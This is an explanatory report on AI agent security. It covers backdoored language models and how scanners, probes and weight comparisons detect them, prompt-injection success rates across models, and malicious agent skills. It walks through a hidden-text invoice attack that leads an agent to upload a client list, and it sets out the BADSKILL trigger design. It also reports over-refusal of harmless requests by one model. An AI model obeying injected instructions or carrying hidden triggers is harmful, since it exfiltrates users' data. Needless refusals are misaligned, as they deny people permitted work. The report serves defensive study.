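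The last step is also difficult to apply to agents. The researchers used one scoring method for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, so harmful tool calls would need a third. The scanner would also need to test the model inside a realistic harness, or it could miss a backdoor like the one in *Kerkoporta* that activated only when a particular Claude Code tool was available.

Later experiments suggest that not every backdoored model leaks its training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried a simplified version of the leaking step on two altered models. The one trained on poisoned data produced its target phrase in 31 of 39 outputs, but never the trigger. The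 other, whose weights Tanveer had edited directly, produced neither, which makes sense because a direct edit involves no poisoned examples to memorise. The scanner may therefore be poor at detecting the neuron edits that other Microsoft researchers have demonstrated.

### Signals inside the model

The scanner can find a date trigger when it is a fixed phrase such as "Current year: 2024". A trigger defined by its meaning is harder to find because a prompt might express it in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a harmful action to a trigger of this kind, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers knew what the backdoor did.

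A defender may be able to detect when a model begins to misbehave without knowing the trigger. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an AUROC above 99% for these probes on deliberately backdoored models. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one.

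Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender rarely has. This is only partly right, because some of the probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that didn't include the trigger. But without a triggered example, the defender can't check whether a probe works on the suspect model or decide how high a score should raise an alarm.

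Some specialised training can also weaken a backdoor that nobody has located. The same analysis cites targeted latent adversarial training, which alters a model's internal activations during training and improved backdoor removal in the models tested. A user could try this on a suspect model, but would still have no trigger to test the result with.

### Comparison with a clean model

Pallakonda and colleagues also measured how far poisoning moves a model's weights. For each block of weights, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

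*D* = max over *w* of |*F*(suspect, *w*) − *F*(original, *w*)|

*F*(*w*) is the share of weights no larger than *w*, so *D* is the widest gap between the two models' weight distributions. All fine-tuning changes weights, so the researchers compared the poisoned model with one they trained the same way on only clean data. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the largest *D* was 0.0030 after clean training and 0.0067 after poisoning. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the values were 0.0280 and 0.0410.

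The clean larger model had moved further than the poisoned smaller one, so no single threshold would have worked for both. A hub would have to train its own clean version of each suspect model, using the publisher's recipe and similar data without the poison. A dishonest publisher has no reason to describe the recipe or the data accurately. The researchers did not test how well the comparison works when the recipe is wrong.

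Their fourth test compared scores on four benchmarks of truthfulness, social bias and excessive refusal, but failed to distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.6 for truthfulness and its clean counterpart 55.3. Both scores were below the unmodified model's 67.0, so a tester could easily have mistaken the ordinary effect of fine-tuning for a sign of tampering. On the refusal benchmark, the poisoned models did better than the clean one.

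Haselhorst and colleagues do not need a recipe. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a larger set of prompts and looks for those where their activations differ most.

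In one test, the backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts that activated the backdoor produced differences about 204 standard deviations above normal. Prompts that only came close to the trigger still scored 3.7 standard deviations above normal, so a tester could notice the subject without guessing the trigger. The method ranked relevant prompts well above chance for all eight backdoors tested, including the one triggered by "DEPLOYMENT".

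The researchers generated most of the test prompts without reference to the backdoors, but they specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for the name of one small firm. All eight backdoors affected text rather than tool calls.

### Adapters

Adapters are easier to examine than whole models because they contain only the changes to a model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a test for LoRA adapters, the most common type. The test checks for unusual patterns in the grids of numbers that the adapter adds to the model, and it doesn't require running the model or knowing the trigger. It cleanly separated harmless from poisoned adapters for three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

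This would suit a hub that receives thousands of adapters, but the researchers needed 400 harmless adapters to calibrate the detector for each base model. Popular models may have that many, though someone has to be confident that they are harmless. If an uploader has merged the adapter into the model, as ProjectDiscovery did, a tester must first subtract the original weights to recover the changes.

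CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (16 November 2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

### Blind forensics on edited weights

Tanveer's November 2026 study examines backdoors that an attacker inserts by directly editing a few weights. One edit changed about 0.0002% of the parameters of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. On eight test prompts, the edited model's most probable next token matched the original's at every position. Comparing the weights with a clean copy still made the edit obvious, because the largest change was 226 standard deviations above the average.

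The comparison is much less useful when the model is supposed to differ from the original. It flagged both a harmless fine-tuned model and a poisoned one, with maximum scores of 14.1 and 14.6 standard deviations respectively. When the model is supposed to be an exact copy, checking its hash takes less work.

Tanveer therefore built a scanner that can also work without a clean copy. It inserts rare and special tokens into typical conversations as possible triggers, then searches the replies for requests to run programs, download files or read files, without carrying them out. In one altered model, it found six tokens that triggered requests to open the computer's calculator.

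The scanner gives one of three verdicts. In a test of 22 models, the results were:

| Model | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The top verdict was reliable in this small test, but the scanner never cleared a model. A hub that blocked every suspicious upload would have blocked all 17 clean ones. Tanveer also refined the rules using some of the same models, so the scanner may do worse on new ones. The backdoored model it failed to identify was related to a GGUF version, which matters because most home users download that format.

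### What theory rules out

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. A test is efficient here if the time it needs does not grow too quickly with the size of the problem. The paper's two main results concern defenders with different access.

The more general result is that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a defender cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ, if the defender can only query the model and not inspect its weights. The proof assumes that unforgeable digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security. Only the attacker has the secret key needed to make an input that activates the backdoor, and finding such an input without the key would be as hard as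 forging a signature.

In the other result, the attacker tampers with the random numbers used to build the model, and the backdoor is undetectable even to a defender who has the complete weights and the training data. But the proof covers only certain simple models, such as networks with one hidden layer whose weights are mostly random, and it assumes that certain hidden patterns in noisy data are hard to find.

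Today's language models have dozens of layers and learn almost all of their weights through training, so this second result doesn't apply to them directly. It doesn't prove that a backdoor in Qwen or Kimi could escape every inspection of the weights, and no one has proved that some inspection would always find one. Some attacks on language models are designed to escape known detectors, so a negative result from any of these tests does less to rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled attacker than one planted by a careless attacker.

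The first result is more relevant to a model behind an API, whose customers can only send inputs and read outputs. It means that no amount of testing this way could rule out every possible backdoor. However, the guarantee requires a trigger that only the attacker can produce, so the attacker would have to get that trigger into the agent's context. A trigger based on the year doesn't meet this condition, since anyone can test a model with different dates.

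Given either result, a backdoor that nobody could find in advance would still have to send its harmful tool call through the harness, where a monitor could examine it.

### Who can run these tests

| Method | User with the weights | API customer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool calls | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling at high temperature | Yes | Only if the provider offers the setting |
| Searching for the trigger with Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No |
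| Reading internal activations | Yes | No |
| Comparing weights with a clean model | Yes, with a suitable clean model | No |

An API customer's test results hold only while the provider keeps serving the same model in the same way. If the provider hosts an open-weight model, the customer can download the weights and scan them, but the result is useful only if the provider is running those same weights.

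The developer of a closed model can test for backdoors better than any outside tester because it has the original training data, the exact training recipe and earlier checkpoints, which the most demanding comparisons require. A careful developer could therefore catch poisoned data that an outsider had slipped in, but its tests don't protect customers if the developer itself planted the backdoor.

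People who run models locally can inspect them but seldom seem to, and the accountant is unlikely to run a trigger scanner. Pallakonda and colleagues write that neither auditing models nor inspecting tool calls is common practice, though they did not measure how many people do either.

With open weights, one competent tester can help everyone who has the same file. A hub could scan popular models, publish the results with each file's hash, and scan again when a better method appears. It would need to scan the quantised copies too.

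The tool-call monitor is the only one of these defences that the accountant could realistically use on their own. Its classifier and its 2-billion-parameter judge are small enough to run on a laptop, and Pallakonda and colleagues are releasing the monitor as open source. An accountant who uses a remote model should still run the judge locally, so that a dishonest router cannot alter its verdicts.

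## Does running the model locally keep data in and attackers out?

An accountant who runs the model locally doesn't need an inference provider, so no outside company receives the prompts, and no router or provider can rewrite a reply on its way to the harness. But the agent still opens email, reads web pages, installs add-ons and sends its own requests, just as it would with a remote model.

| Route | Agent with a local model | Agent with a remote model |
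|---|---|---|
| A provider or router reads or alters traffic | Closed | Open |
| Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and documents | Open | Open |
| Malicious add-ons and updates | Open | Open |
| The agent's own searches, uploads and messages | Open | Open |
| Flaws in the program that runs the model | The user has to install the fix | The provider has to install the fix |

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources and catalogues 284 distinct attacks on agents. Attackers can plant instructions in web pages, emails, documents, tool responses and an agent's stored memory, or put harmful code in add-ons and the packages they install. None of these methods requires access to the machine that runs the model. The sources linked safeguards to attacks in 660 cases but directly assessed the safeguard in only 278.

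An agent can also give away information while doing what it was asked to do. If the accountant asks a local assistant why a client's tax payment failed, and the assistant searches the web for the client's name and the error message, the search company receives both. Even the program that runs the model may send data off the laptop. Ollama, one of the most popular programs for running models at home, also offers large models that run on its own servers, so the accountant has to check which kind they have selected.

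### An invoice that sends out a file

Suppose the accountant's model runs entirely on the laptop, and its weights come from an honest publisher. An attacker emails the firm a PDF invoice with an instruction hidden below the total in white text on a white background. The instruction is to upload the firm's client list to a "supplier portal" so that the supplier can match the payment.

1. The harness opens the message and extracts the text of the PDF, including the white type that the accountant cannot see.
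2. The harness adds this text to the history and passes it to the model on the same laptop.
3. The model returns the correct command for filing the invoice, along with a second command that uploads the client list.
4. The harness runs both, because the accountant has allowed shell commands.
5. The model reports that it has filed the invoice.

The attack uploaded the client list to an unfamiliar address even though the model ran entirely on the laptop. It would have failed if the model had ignored the instruction, the accountant had refused the upload, or a network limit had blocked the address. The steps would be the same with a remote model, except that the provider might have filtered out the instruction.

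Hidden text manipulates agents often enough to be useful to attackers. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested an open-source agent framework with contaminated files and messages, using simulated destinations so that no data escaped. Instructions written in invisible Unicode characters inside files succeeded 25.5% of the time, and text falsely indicating that the agent had finished its task succeeded 17.0%.

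### How often models obey injected instructions

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, works with many different models, so it offers a way to compare them in one harness. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, ran it through 47 attack scenarios with each of six models and counted how many it blocked:

| Model | Weights | Attacks blocked | Response to instructions hidden in a file |
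|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 83.0% | Refused |
| Qwen3 Max | Closed | 68.1% | Refused |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Closed | 48.9% | Varied |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 27.7% | Obeyed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 23.4% | Obeyed |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 17.0% | Obeyed |

Both open models did badly, but so did Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, which blocked two fewer attacks than Kimi K2.5. The overall percentages also cover more than prompt injection, since many scenarios gave the agent a harmful instruction directly. The last column comes from one scenario, in which the user asked for a summary of a file that contained instructions to upload the machine's environment variables. That is much closer to the accountant's situation, though one scenario isn't enough to establish a rate.

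Other tests of OpenClaw give mixed results on how much the model matters. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) found that injection succeeded 37% of the time with the closed GPT-5.2, 35% with the open Llama-4-Maverick and 31% with the open DeepSeek-R1. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) used 205 test cases and found higher attack success rates in more categories with the open Kimi-K2.5 than with the closed GPT-5.4 mini.

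CAISI, a US government centre, calls these attacks agent hijacking. NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and sent out their users' login details.

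A newer open model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, tested models in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. The testers used four malicious tasks, three places to hide instructions and 31 publicly known attacks. For each model, task and hiding place, they chose the attack that worked best in practice trials, as a real attacker might, and then measured how often it succeeded in new trials. None of these attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

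CAISI then used an automated system that kept adapting its attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open models but fewer than the closed American models. This part of the test covered only one task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, which helps explain why CAISI calls GLM-5.2 only "probably" more robust than other open models.

The security company F5 ranked GLM-5.2 much lower that month. The model scored 46.58 on F5's index, compared with 81.13 for the open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and 93.08 for the closed Claude Sonnet 5. The index also counts jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave, so CAISI's test is probably a better guide to how an agent handles a stranger's email.

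People may find attacks that fixed tests don't include. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants wrote the text of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it.

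Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. The rate for Kimi K2, an open model, was 4.8%. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, an attacker would need ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *p*) attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, which is about 138 emails for Claude Opus 4.5 and 14 for Kimi K2. A real attacker would usually need more, because the participants could see the conversation up to that point and were told exactly which action to aim for. But emails cost almost nothing to send, so even a 0.5% success rate is not low enough to rely on.

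Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. But none of the attacks that had beaten the open Qwen3 VL worked when the researchers tried them on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same pattern across the models as a whole.

The competition also covered computer-use agents, which work from screenshots. Attacks on them succeeded 3.13% of the time overall, but 16.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a 2025 study at Microsoft, Jones and colleagues had already used visual overlays to mislead such agents about what they were clicking. An accountant's local agent would see the same advertisements and pop-ups as a remote one.

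### The newest tests of both groups

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven open models, run on the researchers' own server, and twelve closed ones. Each agent had a command line and 40 realistic jobs, such as repairing a program or organising files. The researchers hid instructions in filenames, documents, settings files, archives and the output of commands. Their 56 attacks included stealing keys, creating administrator accounts and inserting backdoors.

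In a simple average across models, attacks succeeded 20.2% of the time against open models and 19.2% against closed ones. The closed average is misleadingly low because a spending limit cut short Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, giving it the lowest rate, 3.2%. Without that model, the closed average is 20.7%.

The open models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, small enough to run at home, but most were a year or two old by then. The closed group included several small, cheap models and none of the newest frontier models. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that closed models are safer as a class, but they don't show how the best current models compare. A separate language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Compared with human reviewers, it tended to miss some successful attacks, so the true rates may be higher.

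In a November 2026 Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues tested more recent models. In each of 100 scenarios, the agent worked on one task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker tried to make it call an unrelated tool, such as one for recording a patient's vital signs. The unrelated call was usually harmless, which separates a model's ability to ignore instructions in outside text from its ability to recognise a dangerous action.

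The attackers were teams of AI agents that proposed injected text, saw how the target responded, shared notes and built on the best attempts. An attack succeeded only if the target called the right tool with almost exactly the right inputs. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash showed "remarkably low resistance", but the attackers also succeeded against the Gemini models. Every target became less resistant as the attackers became more capable.

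Google's researchers were testing their own company's models against competitors', which is a reason for some caution. But they switched off the protections Google runs outside its models, so their comparison was fairer to the open models than CAISI's was.

### Size, age, training and openness

Comparisons of open and closed models often use small, old open models and large, new closed ones. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), attacks using injected documents succeeded 83.8% to 89.7% of the time against three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 55.8% of the time against GPT-4o, and 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. Openness might explain some of the gap between the open and closed models, but so might size, and the two closed models also differ greatly from each other.

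A model's size alone is a poor guide to how well it resists injected instructions. In Nguyen's tests, the larger Llama and Gemma models resisted better than the smaller ones, but the reverse was true of the Qwen models. Attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 25.7% of the time against the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The smaller model was also newer, which may have helped, but newer models were not always safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 and 16.8% of the time against the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5 often carried out the injected instructions alongside the user's task, treating them as a necessary part of the job.

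Training seems to matter more. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on the later Gemini 3 Pro, though both are closed models from the same company. Across the competition, the relationship between general ability and resistance was weak and not statistically significant. Developers of open models could train for resistance too, and GLM-5.2's results suggest some progress is possible.

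Because the weights are open, an attacker can download the accountant's model and practise on it as often as necessary without a provider noticing. The attacker can also use the weights to calculate which changes to a piece of text would make the model more likely to obey it. Kurakin and colleagues cite research that found this technique less effective on larger and more recent models, but the accountant's laptop may be running a small one.

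Together, the tests suggest that the most resistant models in 2026 are closed, but that not all closed models are resistant. The harness also matters. When Nguyen's group repeated successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, only 22.4% worked again. Test results can also be wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) audited one prompt-injection benchmark and found four kinds of defect that could distort its main figure while the results still looked reasonable.

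### Safeguards around a hosted model

A provider can run other programs alongside its model to detect injected instructions in the text an agent reads, as well as harmful requests or replies. It can also suspend accounts, compare suspicious activity across customers and add a filter when a new attack appears. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of these protections. CAISI tested the closed models with their public safeguards on and the open ones without any, because that is how people would use them at home. Some of the closed models' advantage in its results may therefore come from the safeguards rather than the models themselves.

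Local users can add safeguards, but the ready-made ones vary greatly. Nguyen and colleagues tried several on a set of attacks that succeeded 58.2% of the time without any defence:

| Safeguard | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a model that screens for unsafe text | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, a similar model | 43.8% |
| Rewording outside text before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
| Marking where outside text begins and ends | 25.7% |
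| Telling the agent to ignore instructions in outside text | 14.3% |

The accountant can set up the best of these defences by adding a few sentences to the agent's standing instructions. It made some models more useful under attack but lowered Gemma-3-12B's task completion by 16.9 percentage points. The attackers also did not try to get around it. Kurakin and colleagues describe earlier work in which attackers who adapted to twelve published defences raised their success rate from almost zero to more than 90%.

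Shan and colleagues built a stronger safeguard that checked commands against rules and asked a person to approve risky ones. The safeguard raised the share of attacks blocked from 48.9% to 65.9% with GPT 5.3 Codex, but only from 17.0% to 19.1% with DeepSeek V3.2. Most of the attacks that got past DeepSeek evidently didn't match the rules either. Even with the safeguard, DeepSeek blocked far fewer attacks than GPT 5.3 Codex did without it.

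A provider's safeguards can fail as well. OpenAI describes how CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking attack on OpenAI's own agent. The attack bypassed several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI had supplied the agent, the model and the safeguards.

### What the safeguards cost

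Misuse filters also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to analyse the attack on its servers. An accountant investigating a fraudulent invoice could have the same problem, because the files might contain a thief's instructions or malicious code.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some idea of the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Beam is an open model with 501 billion parameters, and its developer trained refusals into the weights instead of relying on outside filters. In tests on 15 kinds of harm, Beam refused 88.9% of harmful requests but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones, and only 70.8% of harmless ones that looked questionable. The tests used conversations about sensitive subjects, so Beam would presumably refuse far fewer routine requests, such as filing an invoice.

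Running a model locally doesn't remove refusals, but the user can choose a model that refuses less or train the refusals away. That can make the model more useful for security work, but it may also make it more willing to carry out an obviously harmful instruction in a stranger's email. Compressing the model seems to make less difference. Reflection found no significant loss of safety in Beam's 8-bit and 4-bit versions, though that result concerns refusals, not prompt injection.

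Provider safeguards also require a person or program to read the user's text and sometimes to keep it. A filter on the accountant's laptop can check everything without sending it anywhere, but it can't detect that attackers have just used the same invoice against a thousand other firms.

### Local servers that anyone can reach

Programs such as Ollama, llama.cpp and vLLM act as inference servers, which load a model and answer requests. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, and it requires no password. Suppose the accountant wants to use the office laptop's model from a phone at home. Changing one setting makes the server accept outside connections, and if the office router lets them through, anyone on the internet can use the model.

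Many people have made this mistake. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that they had counted about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Fewer were probably exposed at any one moment, because home internet addresses change. Nearly half the servers advertised models that could call tools, though such a model is dangerous only if a harness carries out its calls.

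An outsider who finds such a server can use the accountant's graphics card for free, and can also delete models and create new ones through Ollama's interface. The outsider could replace the accountant's model with a copy that has the same name but contains an extra hidden instruction. The accountant's harness would keep sending requests to that name, so the outsider could change the agent's actions, which running the model locally was supposed to prevent.

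Criminals look for these servers. Also in January 2026, Pillar Security reported that its decoy servers had recorded about 35,000 attack sessions, and that a criminal group was reselling access to the AI systems the group had found. The same trade in stolen computing affected customers of remote providers, but here the cost falls on whoever pays for the electricity and hardware.

### Flaws in inference software

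A server can also be vulnerable because of a programming error. Advisories from 2026 describe serious flaws in all three programs:

- In Ollama, a malformed model file could make the server reveal parts of its memory, which might contain prompts or passwords. The security company Cyera disclosed the flaw in May, and version 0.17.1 fixed it.
- In llama.cpp, a negative number in one setting of a request could make the server write outside its allotted memory. An attacker could crash the server that way, and might be able to run code on it.
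- In vLLM, a link to a malicious video could let an attacker run code on a server whose model accepts video. Version 0.14.1 fixed this flaw.

An advisory shows that an attack is possible but doesn't show whether anyone has used it. All three attacks require sending requests to the server, so they are much less dangerous to an accountant whose server accepts none from outside. They are more serious in an office where many people, or an agent that handles outside files, can send requests to a shared machine.

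Remote providers use much of the same software. Many run vLLM, and the intruder at NEAR AI got in through a flaw in SGLang, a similar program. A provider probably has staff who install fixes quickly, while the accountant may not hear about a flaw for months. But an intruder can reach many customers' requests at once at a provider, and only the accountant's on the laptop.

The harness can have flaws of its own, wherever the model runs. At the end of January 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed a flaw that let an attacker take control of the agent when its user clicked a malicious link. The attack worked even if the agent accepted connections only from the user's computer, because the user's browser made the connection.

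### Malicious add-ons

People extend their agents with skills, which are packages of instructions, and sometimes programs, for a particular job. A skill might explain how to fill in a tax form or connect to a bank. OpenClaw's users share skills through a public directory called ClawHub. In February 2026, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It traced 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

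The ClawHavoc skills looked useful and had professional descriptions, but their instructions required the user to install a "prerequisite" first. On Macs this was Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Unlike most attacks on models in this field, ClawHavoc was the work of criminals. It was also simpler than any of them because it didn't need a backdoor or a particular model, so an agent using Claude through Anthropic's service was as exposed as one using Qwen on a laptop.

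A skill's text alone can also carry an attack, because the agent reads it as instructions and may trust it more than it trusts an email. In the tests of DeepSeek's harness, injection through skills succeeded 16.0% of the time.

Someone who reads a skill's code and instructions can catch many of these attacks. Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BADSKILL*, studied one that such a reader would probably miss, in which the attacker hides the decision to attack inside a small model that comes with the skill. The trigger is a combination of ordinary settings. If *x* is the user's request and the attacker has chosen *m* settings, each with a particular value, then

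Γ(*x*) = 1[setting 1 matches] × 1[setting 2 matches] × … × 1[setting *m* matches]

Each factor is 1 if that setting has the chosen value and 0 otherwise, so Γ is 1 only when all the settings match. A skill for summarising documents might run its hidden action only when somebody asks for a short summary, as a table, in a formal style. The attacker trains the small model to recognise the full combination, using many examples in which all but one of the settings match. The skill runs the hidden action whenever the model's score passes a chosen threshold.

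Across eight small models, the hidden action ran in 97.5% to 99.5% of triggered requests on average. In a separate test, poisoning 3% of the training examples produced a rate of 91.7%. The skills' accuracy on other requests was at most 4.2 percentage points below that of clean skills. The researchers worked in a simulation modelled on OpenClaw, and their hidden action only wrote a harmless marker file. Nobody has reported finding this attack on a public directory.

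A user who chooses a main model carefully can therefore still install a second, hostile model inside an add-on. This second model usually runs on the user's machine, even if the main one is remote. Its code also runs without waiting for a tool call from the main model, so a monitor that checks only those calls could miss what it does.

Updates create a similar problem, because a skill that was harmless when the accountant installed it can become harmful later, as LiteLLM did when an attacker published malicious releases. Pinning a version that somebody has read prevents this, but it also delays security fixes.

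## Can remote inference be made verifiable?

An accountant who needs a model too large for their laptop has to run it on someone else's computer, and usually has to trust what the provider says happens there. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a remote machine is running, lets the laptop check that software before sending any data. The statement comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the processor isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the machine's administrators.

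### How the laptop checks a remote machine

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from a Stanford group, and Xie and colleagues describe much the same sequence:

1. The processor sets aside memory for the protected software and stops other programs on the machine from reading or changing it.
2. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the exact software it has loaded.
3. The laptop sends a fresh random number. The hardware returns a signed statement containing that number, the measurement and a fingerprint of the encryption key that the protected software will use for this connection. The signature traces back to a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
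4. The laptop checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
5. If everything matches, the laptop and the protected software agree on a secret key, and the laptop sends the prompt encrypted with it.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement. The software's publisher normally supplies the expected measurement. If the publisher also releases the source code and a repeatable way to build it, anyone can rebuild the software and confirm the measurement.

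Large models run mostly on graphics cards, so the protection has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server whose Intel processor and NVIDIA cards each produce a signed report and encrypt the traffic between them. Chutes, a company that hosts open models, warns that some services attest only the processor, which leaves prompts and weights on the card open to whoever controls the machine. Chutes is describing its competitors, but customers can check whether a service supplies a report from the card.

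The protection used to be slow. In *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments*, a simple set-up on an older NVIDIA card, the H100, ran 1.87 times slower inside a TEE. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software as shipped. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

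Encryption hides the text from the operator, but the operator can still see which account sent a request, when, how large it was, how long the reply took and how many tokens to bill. Those details would be enough to show that the accountant's firm had worked all night before a filing deadline. Xie and colleagues also cite research that reconstructed text from the sizes and timing of the pieces in which a reply arrived. Padding the pieces to a uniform size would hide part of this pattern, but their system doesn't pad them.

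### A router that cannot read its traffic

That system, AEGIS, is a router split into two parts. The larger part runs on the operator's ordinary machine, manages accounts and billing, and chooses which provider account to use. The smaller part, a program inside a TEE, handles the text, passing each request to the provider and each reply to the user unchanged. The approved providers' addresses are part of the measured program, so the operator can choose among them but can't send the text anywhere else. A program on the user's computer sends a request only after the attestation check has passed.

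Xie and colleagues tried four attacks on an ordinary router and on AEGIS: rewriting a command, swapping a package name, altering replies only under chosen conditions, and copying credentials. All four worked on the ordinary router and none worked on AEGIS, because each requires readable text.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay without a TEE added 3.7 milliseconds, so the TEE accounted for 2 milliseconds. For a 4 MB request, which might contain several screenshots, the added delay was 183 milliseconds. A model call takes about a second, so the accountant would hardly notice the delay.

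Someone still has to check that the protected program does nothing harmful. At 851 lines, it is short enough for one person to read. The researchers planted ten faults in copies of it and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm about the clean version. An operator trying to hide a fault might choose a subtler one. The prototype runs on Amazon's protected hardware, so its users also have to trust Amazon.

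AEGIS makes using a router about as safe as connecting directly to the provider, except that the router's operator can still see the traffic pattern and refuse service. It doesn't protect users from the provider, which still reads every prompt and writes every reply.

### Services that run models in protected hardware

Protecting the prompt from the provider requires running the model itself inside a TEE. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the best-known service designed to keep user data from its own operator, handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. Before sending a request, the phone checks a public log to confirm that the server runs only software Apple has published. The server is supposed to keep no user data after handling the request.

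In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA cards. Apple's own servers remain in use (InfoQ, 2026). According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, and attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors for parts that could leak user data. Apple promised to publish all the software for inspection but said the full set of protections would be phased in over the summer. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that the software running the host machines is open source.

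Apple also gives researchers a version of the server to test. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how Drinor, a researcher there, found a flaw in the program that sets up a server as it starts. An attacker who controlled the server's configuration could write files anywhere on the server and redirect its activity records to an outside machine. In the published source code, the function that should have checked the configuration contained no code. Apple paid Drinor $150,000. Outsiders could find the flaw because Apple had let them examine the software, but it had been present in software that phones were set to trust.

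Meta hired Trail of Bits to audit the protected system that runs AI features in WhatsApp. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the measurement left out some tables describing the machine's hardware, an omission Meta has since corrected. The system also accepted whatever security patch level the firmware reported, instead of checking AMD's certificate. An attacker running old, vulnerable firmware could therefore have claimed it was up to date.

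Google plans to add lasting memory to its Private AI Compute service, according to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). That would suit an agent that works on the same accounts every month, but it would also give the operator something new to attack, because a TEE that stores data has to detect when somebody replaces that data with an older copy.

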